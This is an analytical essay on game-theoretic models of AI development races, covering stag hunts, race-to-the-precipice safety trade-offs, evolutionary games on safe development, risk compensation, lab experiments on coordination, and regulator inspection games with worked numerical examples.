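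Other estimates concern different events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as an event with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or privacy. Most such events would still leave the winner of an AI race able to benefit from winning, so they are not accidents in Dalrymple's sense. IDM also mentions an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. Extinction is closer to an accident in the model, although this estimate leaves out a permanent loss of human power.

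Irving also thinks that companies exaggerate how far they face a pure coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. In Dalrymple's model, being safe alone is the better choice only if the accident risk exceeds about 93%, because the mainstream rival nearly always wins. Someone who agrees with Irving could reply that a company has reasons to avoid causing a catastrophe itself, even if a competitor might cause one instead. The model doesn't include those reasons, because every accident has a payoff of 0 whoever causes it.

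### How patient are the players?

Players who choose safe design give up earnings now for earnings after the restriction ends, so it appeals less to impatient players. In the main example, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma at a discount rate above about 9.5% and deadlock above about 22%. At 8% it is still a stag hunt, but the required trust rises from 57% to 81%.

Dalrymple's 5.33% is a rate for overnight loans between banks, which carry almost no risk. Investors in a technology company generally expect a higher return. Many companies set a "hurdle rate", the lowest yearly return at which they will approve a project. A company that applied a 15% hurdle rate to safe design would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and a venture fund that applied 25% would be in deadlock.

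Hurdle rates can't directly replace Dalrymple's rate, though, because they usually include compensation for the chance that a project fails, and his model already counts accidents and lost races separately. Using the whole 15% in his formula would count some of that risk twice. The rate in his formula should cover only the return investors want for waiting and the risk that the player won't be around to collect the payoff. For a company that discounts at 5.33%, even a 4% chance each year of going bankrupt or losing control of its technology is enough to put it just inside the prisoner's dilemma.

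If unrestricted AI's earnings grew by 3% a year instead of staying constant, more of their value would come after the restriction, and the main example would remain a stag hunt at higher discount rates, up to about 12.7%.

The thesis includes one sensitivity chart, which varies the accident risk of mainstream AI. It uses a discount rate of 1%, which Dalrymple labels a "distant future" rate, while his main chart uses 5.33%. At 1%, a safe player keeps about 92% of mainstream AI's value, and the stag hunt begins at an accident risk of about 9%. Someone who read only that chart could easily think the equilibrium is much less sensitive to accident risk than it is in the main example. The table below gives the required trust at both rates.

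| Accident risk with mainstream AI | Required trust at 5.33% | Required trust at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (survey median) | Prisoner's dilemma | 97% |
| 18% (survey average) | Prisoner's dilemma | 79% |
| 40% | 82% | 43% |
| 50% (Dalrymple's value) | 57% | 32% |
| 60% | 38% | 22% |

Very patient players could therefore be in a stag hunt even with the survey's estimates, but they would need to trust each other almost completely. A 1% discount rate might suit a government that cares about future generations, but a company that has to raise money every year is unlikely to use it.

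### More players, and players who differ

More than two companies and states are developing advanced AI. Suppose there are five players, one defector is enough to spoil cooperation, and the payoffs stay the same. Each player then needs all four rivals to choose safe design. If the rivals choose independently, each with probability *p*, then *p*⁴ must be above 57%, so *p* must be above about 87%. With the perception that follows success, *p* must be above about 96%.

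This calculation may be too pessimistic. Players who see the same evidence are likely to make similar choices, so trusting four of them may not be much harder than trusting one. If five players had equal chances in a mainstream race, each would expect 0.14 from it instead of 0.275, so racing would be a worse alternative to cooperation. A defector who is far behind also might not spoil the outcome.

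Dalrymple's model assumes equally strong players, but real competitors are usually unequal. Suppose a leader wins 80% of the time when both players make the same choice, 99% when only the laggard chooses safe design, and 20% when only the leader does. These odds are made up, but with the other parameters of the main example, the leader's required trust is about 60% and the laggard's is about 40%. The leader needs more trust because it has more to lose by giving up a race it would probably win. But if its lead were so large that it could win at least 60% of the time even when restricted by safe design, the leader should choose safe design whatever the laggard does, and the laggard would then do best to choose it too.

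The order of moves matters even more. In the main example, if A can publicly commit to safe design before B chooses, B does better by following. A can also be fairly sure that B will race if A does. Racing therefore gives A 0.275, while committing to safe design gives it 0.66 if B follows and 0.08 if B races. A should commit if it thinks B is at least 34% likely to follow, compared with 57% when both choose at once. At the perception after success, the difference is larger, with thresholds of 44% for a first mover and 87% for simultaneous choices.

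This works only if B sees A's commitment and believes that A can't reverse it. A proof certificate can show B that a particular system meets its specification, but not that A has no other system elsewhere. How rivals might check each other over many years is a question for repeated games and treaties.

The players may also disagree about the accident risk. If A puts it at 50% and B puts it at 20%, B thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and will choose mainstream AI. If A knows this, it should do the same, even though its own payoffs are those of a stag hunt. In a two-player race, the more optimistic player can therefore determine the outcome for both. If decision-makers' estimates of mainstream accident risk were spread like the answers to the AI Impacts survey, at most 26% of them would think they were in a stag hunt in the main example. A player facing a rival drawn at random from that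 group could not reach 57% trust. Persuading one worried company to build safely would change little unless its competitors became worried as well.

### What do people do in stag hunts?

Game theory identifies the equilibria of a stag hunt but does not settle which one people will reach. Economists have studied this in laboratory experiments, but only with small sums of money, so the stakes were much lower than they are with AI.

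van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, used a version for many players. Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without seeing the others' choices. Everyone earned more when the lowest number in the group was higher, but anyone who chose above the lowest paid a penalty. All seven numbers are equilibria if everyone picks the same one, and everyone prefers 7. In such experiments, choices tend to fall quickly to the lowest number. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, argues that the pattern comes from players' uncertainty about what the others will do.

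The calculation for five players would suggest this result. In a group of fifteen, with the payoffs of Dalrymple's main example, each player would have to be about 96% likely to cooperate. Cooperation is harder in the experiment than in an AI race in one respect, because one cautious person lowers everyone's result, however weak that person's position.

With two players, the results vary much more. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combines data from eight earlier experiments with 970 subjects. In the games where cooperation was not risk-dominant, which were the majority, the share of subjects who cooperated ranged from 0% to 90% by the eighth round. We therefore can't use risk dominance to predict whether a particular group will cooperate.

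They then ran their own experiment, in which students played 16 different stag hunts in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Mutual cooperation always paid 90 points and mutual defection 60, while the payoffs for cooperating or defecting alone varied from game to game. The table gives some results from the main version, with the required trust calculated from the payoffs.

| Required trust | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 15 |
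|---|---|---|
| 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 55% | 56% | 36% |
| 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 86% | 51% | 21% |
| 91% | 40% | 9% |

Subjects generally cooperated more when less trust was required, and the differences grew with experience. Dalrymple's main example requires 57% trust, which by this measure puts it among games where only about a third of subjects were still cooperating at the end. The perception after success requires 87% trust, close to the level in a game where 21% of subjects were cooperating at the end.

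The game that required 80% is an exception. More of its players cooperated at the end than in the games that required 47% or 55%, probably because they lost less by cooperating alone. They lost 20 points that way and stood to gain 30 from mutual cooperation. In Dalrymple's main example, a player loses 0.19 by being safe alone and gains 0.38 from joint safe design, so the loss is half the gain. That ratio is lower than in any game in the experiment, which makes the main example look somewhat better than its 57% suggests. At the perception after success, the loss is more than three-quarters of the gain.

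The setting also affected cooperation, which was considerably higher when Dal Bó and colleagues had other students play just one of the games on its own. In a game that required 62% trust, cooperation rose with experience to a high level. It's not obvious that playing 16 abstract games on one screen resembles an AI company's dealings with the same rivals over talent, customers and government contracts at the same time. Jagau (2024), in *To Catch a Stag*, designed an experiment to separate the appeal of the better equilibrium from the safety of the risk-dominant choice, and found that each affects decisions independently.

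Talking might help players reach the better equilibrium, though Charness (2000) discusses the game theorist Robert Aumann's doubts about this. With Dalrymple's payoffs, a player who secretly intends to race gets 0.51 if its rival chooses safe design and 0.28 if the rival doesn't, so it has a reason to promise safe design. Since honest and dishonest players would make the same promise, a careful listener should learn nothing from it.

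In several experiments, subjects nevertheless cooperated much more often when they could exchange non-binding messages. People may be more honest than Aumann's argument allows, or they may treat a promise as a hint about which equilibrium to aim for. Messages seem less reliable when one player knows more about the payoffs than the other. In one such experiment, they helped the better-informed player only when the risks were low. AI companies know more about their own systems than their rivals do, and the risks are high.

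We can't infer from these experiments how a board or a government would behave. The subjects were mostly playing for a few dollars, knew the exact payoffs and could learn from one round to the next. Players in Dalrymple's model choose only once, and real companies and governments don't agree on what the payoffs are.

### Was the model meant to be a forecast?

A defender of the model could say that most of these objections miss its purpose. Dalrymple presents it as "the simplest possible" framework, and claims only that success would enable a cooperative equilibrium under plausible assumptions. One plausible example is enough to show that something is possible. The model is therefore a coherent reply to anyone who argues that no technical result would ever change the incentives to race, whether or not it predicts what people will do.

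The direction of the model's advice is also less sensitive to its assumptions than its numbers are. Whatever the accident risks and the odds of winning, a higher α makes matching a safe rival more attractive and reduces the disadvantage of being safe alone. Making the restriction shorter or more profitable therefore always lowers the required trust, even when it doesn't create a new equilibrium.

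However, the defence works only if the people who would have to act on the example find it plausible. Dalrymple's research target of less than 15 years and more than 5% of mainstream AI's value assumes the 50% accident risk. If the players believed the risk was 18%, and safe design earned 16.9% in the meantime, the restriction could last no more than about four and a half years before the game became a prisoner's dilemma. If they believed it was 10%, the restriction could last only about two years.

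The calculation also suggests that credible evidence that mainstream AI is dangerous could create the cooperative equilibrium without any improvement in safe design. His main chart leaves this out because it holds accident risk fixed. With a ten-year restriction, players who now believe the risk is 18% would just barely enter the stag hunt if they came to believe it was 35%. Evidence that mainstream AI is safer than they feared would push them the other way and make verified systems harder to sell, even if those systems kept improving.

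## When does competition lead developers to skip verification?

In Dalrymple's model, a player either restricts all of its advanced AI or restricts none of it. Real developers can also choose something in between, such as proving less about a system, using a rougher world model, or releasing the product before finishing the proof. Race models describe how much safety developers will give up for speed. They cover safety precautions in general rather than formal proofs, but the same reasoning applies to verification because it also takes time and effort.

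### How much safety will a team give up?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

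Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind losing, and at 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster. Dalrymple's assumptions correspond to an enmity of 0.9 towards a rival with mainstream AI and 0.01 towards a rival with safe design.

The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 1, the weakest possible team can catch the strongest by dropping every precaution, but if µ is 5, doing so closes only a fifth of the gap between them.

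Suppose that *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and that all choose safety level *s*. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount δ raises its chance of winning by δ/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added δ to its own risk of disaster. In equilibrium, the gain and the loss are equal:

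*s* × *e*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

With full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 in a two-team race and 0.2 in a five-team race. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own recklessness.

The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for three states of knowledge.

| µ | Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
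|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, teams are safest when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to make up for it. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team only has to stay ahead of the second, so its safety depends on the size of its lead. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, and the top two teams take almost no precautions if they know they are almost level.

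Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

Reducing enmity between teams always helps. If the winner shared its gains as generously as Dalrymple assumes for safe design, two teams who knew nothing about capabilities would take full precautions whenever µ was at least 0.02. Sharing the gains would therefore lead teams to keep verifying even in a race where cutting corners was very effective.

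A test of whether this model describes a real race would compare the time a developer saves by skipping verification with the time that separates the strongest and weakest competitors. If skipping saves two months and competitors could be up to a year apart, µ is about 6. With two fully hostile teams who know each other's capabilities, the risk is about 16%. If skipping saves the whole year, µ is 1 and the risk is 67%.

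### When does safe development fail to spread?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team calculates its best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses an evolutionary game, in which developers copy whoever earns more. Safe developers take *W* rounds on average to finish the race. They pay a cost *c* each round and move at speed 1, while unsafe developers pay nothing and move at speed *s* > 1. Each round, competitors divide an income *b* in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a large prize *B*, or they share it if they finish together.

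A developer that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that destroys everything it has earned. A developer that is unsafe only some of the time faces a proportionally smaller risk.

In their main example, *c* is 1, *b* is 4, *s* is 1.5, *B* is 10,000 and *W* is 100. The table shows the average payoff per round if nobody detects unsafe work. The last column classifies each case using the games from the first section.

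| Setback risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 | 137 | 0.6 | 69 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 51 | 61 | 0.6 | 31 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 51 | 46 | 0.6 | 23 | Stag hunt, unsafe is risk-dominant |
| 90% | 51 | 15 | 0.6 | 8 | Stag hunt, safe is risk-dominant |

Because the prize is so large, the outcome depends on two conditions. Two unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones, but each loses its winnings with probability *p*. Both do better by being safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. Safety spreads through the population if it is risk-dominant, which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*). The factor of 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one.

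When *s* is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%, and they divide races into three regions:

- Above 78%, developers become safe without any intervention, since unsafe ones lose their earnings too often.
- Between 33% and 78%, everyone would do better if all were safe, but unsafe development spreads.
- Below 33%, risk-taking is better for all the developers, and it spreads.

Intervening to make developers act more safely is warranted only in the middle region. Above it, a rule would change nothing, and below it, a rule would slow down work whose benefits to the developers exceed the risk. But "better for all" means better for the competing developers. Han and colleagues find the same regions when a setback also harms rival developers, but they don't count losses to people outside the race. If a grid controller's failure blacks out a million households, society may want verification at a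 risk well below 33%.

A faster verification tool would solve the problem only if it eliminated the delay. If *s* falls from 1.5 to 1.1, the thresholds become 9% and 70%. The middle region widens because verification becomes worthwhile at much lower risks, but an unsafe developer who is only slightly faster still takes the whole prize.

As the number of teams grows, the upper threshold rises and the region where developers become safe by themselves eventually disappears, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer. Adding developers who start safe and then copy their rival's last move doesn't help. This strategy often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but in a short race the prize is lost before the strategy can work.

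The length of the race also matters. If the prize is so distant that *b* exceeds *B*/*W*, safe developers do well, and the chance of detection matters more than speed. Safe development can then spread even where the competitors would have been better off taking more risks.

To place a real market in one of the three regions, an analyst would need to know how many times longer development takes with verification than without, and how likely an unverified product is to fail badly enough to wipe out its developer's gains. The analyst would also need to check that most of the expected profit comes from being first rather than from ordinary sales along the way.

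### Rewards, punishments and pledges

Developers can also try to influence each other. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds safe developers who punish or reward their competitors. A punisher slows down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, and a rewarder speeds up a safe one by sharing staff or knowledge. Both give up some of their own speed to do so.

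The table uses the same numbers as before and shows how high the setback risk must be for punishers or rewarders to be risk-dominant against unsafe developers.

| Incentive | Speed the giver loses | Change in the other's speed | Risk must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 78% |
| Punishment | 1 | −1 | 60% |
| Punishment | 0.3 | −1 | No minimum |
| Reward | 1 | +1 | 78% |
| Reward | 0.3 | +1 | 62% |
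| Reward | 1.5 | +3 | 44% |

Punishment promotes safety even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. Rewards promote safety only if the recipient gains more than the giver loses. Developers who give rewards remain rare, because safe developers who accept rewards without giving any earn more. They still help safety spread, because they can displace unsafe developers before being displaced themselves by other safe developers.

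The third row shows how punishment can go too far. A punisher who slows from 1 to 0.7 can overtake an unsafe rival who slows from 1.5 to 0.5. Punishers then win at any level of risk, including levels where all the competitors would prefer the faster, riskier work. Rewards don't have this effect in the model, so Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and punishment when the risk is known to be high.

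*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably promote safety when their competitors are almost as safety-conscious.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to punish developers without knowing the risk in advance. Before the race, developers may pledge to be safe, and the pledge takes effect only if both sides agree. Anyone who breaks it can be punished by the other developer or by an outside institution, but a developer who never pledged is free to take risks.

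At a setback risk of 60%, two developers who keep their pledge get 51 each per round, minus whatever they give up to make it. A developer who refuses to pledge gets 31, because its rival is unsafe too. One who pledges and then cheats gets 61 if nobody punishes it, but about 22 if its partner gives up 1 unit of speed to slow it by 1. If the partner has to give up only 0.3 units to punish it, the cheat loses the race. At a risk of 10%, however, two developers who don't pledge get 69 each, so they take the risk and nobody punishes them.

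Han and colleagues found that pledges with sanctions led to the socially better result in every kind of short race they considered. Committed developers' threat to be unsafe towards those who refuse to pledge can't be the whole explanation, because safety levels were similar when committed developers stayed safe regardless.

The mechanism depends on partners noticing a broken pledge in time to slow the developer that broke it. Testing it in practice means measuring how often someone detects a broken pledge during development and how much delay follows. A proof certificate could help, since a developer that promised one and can't produce it has visibly broken its pledge.

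### Can cheaper verification increase the risk?

People tend to take more risks when an activity becomes safer, an effect called risk compensation. Competition can strengthen this effect. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. Each state can use the most powerful version it can build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait.

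In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state tries to use it. If the powerful version's chance is below about 17%, both states always use it. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits, and the leader uses the weaker version until they are level. Above 20%, the leader waits as well, and both use only the weaker version if they draw level. These results describe the safest equilibrium at each level of risk. The overall chance of disaster is therefore lowest when the powerful version is either very safe or too dangerous to use, and making it modestly safer can make a disaster more likely.

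In a simplified example, two developers compete to supply a grid controller. Each can offer a limited controller with a complete proof and a 1% chance of disaster, or a powerful controller with a partial proof and a 25% chance. The grid uses only the winner's controller. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, and a powerful controller beats a limited one 70% of the time. Without a disaster, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0.7. A disaster is worth 0 to both.

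| Situation | Both limited | Powerful against limited | Limited against powerful | Both powerful | What both choose | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new tool: powerful controller has 25% risk | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.64 | Limited | 1% |
| Tool A: powerful controller has 5% risk | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.81 | Powerful | 5% |
| Tool B: powerful controller has 0.5% risk | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.85 | Powerful | 0.5% |

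Tool A makes parts of the powerful controller easier to verify and reduces that controller's risk by four-fifths. But both developers now switch from the limited controller to the powerful one, so the chance of disaster rises from 1% to 5%. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, as each gets a payoff of 0.81 but would get 0.84 if both had kept the limited controller.

Tool B verifies enough of the powerful controller to make it safer than the limited one, so the switch is an improvement. Tool A would also have helped if the powerful controller had started with an 8% risk, because both developers would already have been using that controller and the tool would have reduced the chance of disaster from 8% to 5%.

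A third kind of tool makes the limited, fully verified controller more competitive. Suppose Tool A already exists, and the new tool lets the limited controller beat a powerful one 44% of the time instead of 30%. Both developers then do better by returning to the limited controller, and the chance of disaster falls back to 1%. Stafford and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers might sometimes do more good by improving a less powerful version that could replace the dangerous one.

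Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a related model that Trager built with Stafford, Dafoe and others. In that model, competition can cancel out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but the organisation considers an increase in total risk highly unlikely in practice. Such an increase would require an improvement that applied to every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. The more likely danger is that verification tools achieve less than their developers hope.

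Enmity between rivals either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged, but it also makes safety improvements more likely to help, because hostile rivals may already be using the most dangerous version they have. Modeling Cooperation reaches a similar conclusion about companies that care little about safety. They already operate near the limit of performance, so they can't take much more risk in response to a safer technology.

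If developers are holding back a more capable system because they consider it unsafe, partial verification may give them a reason to release it. If they have already released everything they can build, better verification should reduce the risk. A gatekeeper would avoid the problem if developers used it consistently, because it would stop the powerful controller from acting outside the part the proof covers.

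### Are developers who fall behind more dangerous?

Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A state that is slightly behind may use a technology it barely understands, because that is its only chance of winning. If it catches up, it can achieve the same performance more safely. Catching up has this effect when enmity is high and the less advanced technology still works fairly well. When enmity is moderate, or the state that is behind has almost no chance of winning, that state tends to wait, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

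In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a small lead makes the strongest team reckless. Teams in that model make a single choice about safety and have no option to delay it while they learn more. Which model fits better depends on whether a developer expects to find a safer way to build the same thing by delaying release.

Secrecy about capabilities may reduce the temptation to cut corners in a single race, but it also prevents each firm from checking that its rival has slowed down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to sustain a slower pace.

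*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the pressure to race into three parts: impatience, the harm a disaster would do to others, and the contest for the prize. This division could help in choosing a remedy. Making developers pay for damage to others addresses the second part, but a developer who expects to lose everything by coming second would still have a reason to hurry.

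Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested such incentives on 338 people, recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each round's payoffs matched those in the evolutionary model with *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5. A race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

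Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. A player who won or tied could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

With these payoffs, the three maximum risks fall into the evolutionary model's three regions, so the model predicts that participants will behave much more safely at 90% than at 60%. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance and found no significant difference. A separate test of participants' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

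Developers may skip verification when skipping it once is enough to win and is much less risky than never verifying. In a nine-round race where the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, a developer can beat a rival who always chooses Safe by choosing Unsafe once, which brings only a 10% chance of a setback. That developer's expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe. The original evolutionary model leaves out this option because its unsafe developers skip precautions in every round. Real developers can skip one check just before a deadline, so even a very high risk from never verifying may not deter them from doing so.

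The experiment's main positive findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned. The clearest is that participants tended to copy their rivals' choices. When a participant was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

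The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a participant was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When the participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, being ahead was associated with slightly higher estimated odds of choosing Unsafe. These are associations between choices in a long sequence, so they don't show that one choice caused the next.

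The participants risked only their own winnings, while an AI disaster could harm many others, and a company has more to consider than an anonymous player in a short online game. But if real developers follow their rivals as the participants did, we should see the time they spend on verification fall soon after a competitor releases a less thoroughly verified product, even when their own estimate of the risk has not changed.

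## What makes a regulator check and users trust the result?

A rule that developers must verify their systems has little effect unless someone checks that they follow it, and checking costs money. Suppose the developer of a grid controller saves £2m by skipping verification but pays a £20m fine if caught. An inspection costs the regulator £0.5m and always reveals any violation, and catching a violation is worth £5m to the regulator. The table shows the payoffs of this inspection game in millions of pounds, with the developer's first.

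| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer skips** | −18, 4.5 | 2, 0 |
| **Developer verifies** | 0, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

In every cell, one side would rather change its choice, so the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. If the regulator inspects with probability *q*, the developer gains 2 − 20*q* on average by skipping, which is zero when *q* is 10%. If the developer skips with probability *p*, the regulator gains 5*p* − 0.5 on average by inspecting, which is zero when *p* is 10%. So in equilibrium, the regulator inspects 10% of the time and the developer violates the rule 10% of the time.

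Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs, which has some odd consequences.

| Change to the example | Inspections | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| An inspection costs £0.05m instead of £0.5m | 10% | 1% |
| The fine is £40m instead of £20m | 5% | 10% |
| Skipping saves £1m instead of £2m | 5% | 10% |

An automatic proof check might reduce the cost of an inspection this much, in which case violations fall to 1%. But if research makes verification cheaper for developers, as in the last row, violations stay at 10% because the regulator inspects less. In this game, making proofs easier to check increases compliance more than making them easier to produce, unless producing them becomes so cheap that developers save nothing by skipping verification.

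### Do bigger fines help?

Doubling the fine halves inspections and leaves violations unchanged. It slightly raises the share of developers who skip verification and get away with it, from 9% to 9.5%. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved the general result using speeding drivers and the police. He compares a driver deciding whether to speed with someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella. The chance of rain doesn't depend on what people do, but the police patrol less when drivers slow down. He named the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who thought he was alone until he found a footprint.

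Tsebelis accepts that a higher penalty will probably reduce violations at first. The police then find fewer offenders and relax enforcement, and drivers notice and speed up again. The same happens if the government rewards people for obeying the law instead of punishing them for breaking it. He argues that neither side has to calculate the equilibrium, because both will reach it if they keep switching to whatever has recently worked better for them. He developed the argument further in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990).

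Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, object that the two sides' payoffs are usually linked. In their example of tax evasion, the revenue agency collects the fine, so a higher fine gives it more reason to inspect. If the regulator in the example above kept the £20m fine and cared about nothing else, the violation rate would be 2.5%, and doubling the fine would halve it to 1.25%.

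They also doubt that anyone deliberately randomises. At the equilibrium, each side does equally well whatever it chooses, so neither has a reason to use exactly the right probabilities. They suggest that each side instead makes a definite choice based on small private considerations, such as the agency's true costs, and that the choice only looks random to the other side. This makes the equilibrium more believable but barely changes how often people break the rule, so their point about linked payoffs is a stronger objection to Tsebelis.

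Chiarini and Marzano conclude from Italy's experience with tax evasion that severe penalties deter people only if punishment is certain and the government can enforce it. A £40m fine would do little to deter a start-up with £5m in the bank.

### Can the regulator commit in advance?

Tsebelis's result also depends on the regulator being free to inspect less when developers comply. In a leader-follower version of the game, which Chiarini and Marzano credit to Andreozzi, the inspector moves first. If the regulator announces that it will inspect slightly more than 10% of developers, and everyone believes it, all developers verify and inspections cost about £0.05m per developer. Doubling the fine now helps, because the regulator can get all developers to verify by inspecting just over 5% of them.

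The regulator has to keep paying for inspections that find nothing, which a finance ministry may see as waste. It also has to want compliance. A regulator that cared only about catching violators would do better to announce an inspection rate slightly below 10%. Every developer would then skip verification, and the regulator would gain about £0.45m per developer by catching some of them. It would prefer full compliance only if each violation also did more than £0.5m of damage that it cared about. Paying a regulator according to the number of violations it finds can therefore backfire.

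An automatic check would make it easier for the regulator to commit to checking. At £0.05m per check, checking every developer's certificate would cost the same as sending inspectors to a tenth of the developers. The regulator could also refuse to connect any controller without a valid certificate, so nobody would have to decide each year whether to inspect.

However, the checker will pass a correct proof of a bad specification, so someone has to read the specification. Suppose a developer can save £1.5m by proving a specification that ignores blackouts in small districts. If a review costs £0.5m and finding a weak specification is worth £5m, the regulator faces the original game again. It reviews 7.5% of specifications, and developers submit weak ones 10% of the time. Cheap proof checking would nearly eliminate missing proofs but would not solve this problem. Developers may also dispute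 what counts as weak.

### Why would a regulator enforce the rule?

The calculations so far assume that catching a violation is worth £5m to the regulator. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, start from the case where the regulator gains nothing by catching anyone. Their evolutionary game has three populations:

- Users either trust an AI system and adopt it, or don't.
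- Developers either comply with safety rules, at extra cost, or don't.
- Regulators either enforce the rules, at extra cost, or don't.

The table gives the payoffs when the user adopts, using Alalawi and colleagues' main parameters. An unsafe system is assumed to give users a fifth of the benefit of a safe one.

| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
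| Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Complies | Doesn't enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Doesn't comply | Enforces | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Doesn't comply | Doesn't enforce | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |

If the user doesn't adopt, nobody gains anything, but compliant developers and enforcing regulators still pay 0.5 for their efforts.

The regulator earns income from adoption, for example through a tax on sales, whether or not it enforces anything. Enforcing costs 0.5, and punishing an unsafe developer costs another 0.5. The regulator therefore always does better by not enforcing, and developers then have no reason to comply. A larger fine doesn't help, since nobody imposes it. Users then adopt unsafe AI if it is still somewhat useful to them, and adopt nothing if it is harmful.

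One remedy is for governments to reward regulators that catch unsafe developers. Suppose the reward is worth 1.5 after the cost of punishing, and all users adopt. Regulators then do better by enforcing if more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by complying if more than a third of regulators enforce. This is the inspection game again, but in large populations. In simulations, Alalawi and colleagues find that the populations can cycle. Regulators enforce when developers are unsafe, developers then comply, and regulators stop enforcing because they have nobody left to catch. If unsafe AI harms users, trust may never develop.

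The other remedy is for users to adopt AI only if the regulator has a good record. A regulator that doesn't enforce then loses its income of 4, so it has a reason to keep enforcing even when every developer complies. If enforcement costs 0.5 and there is no government reward, enforcing is worthwhile once about one user in seven follows this rule. Developers have a higher threshold and comply only if the share of users who adopt, multiplied by the share of regulators who enforce, is above a third.

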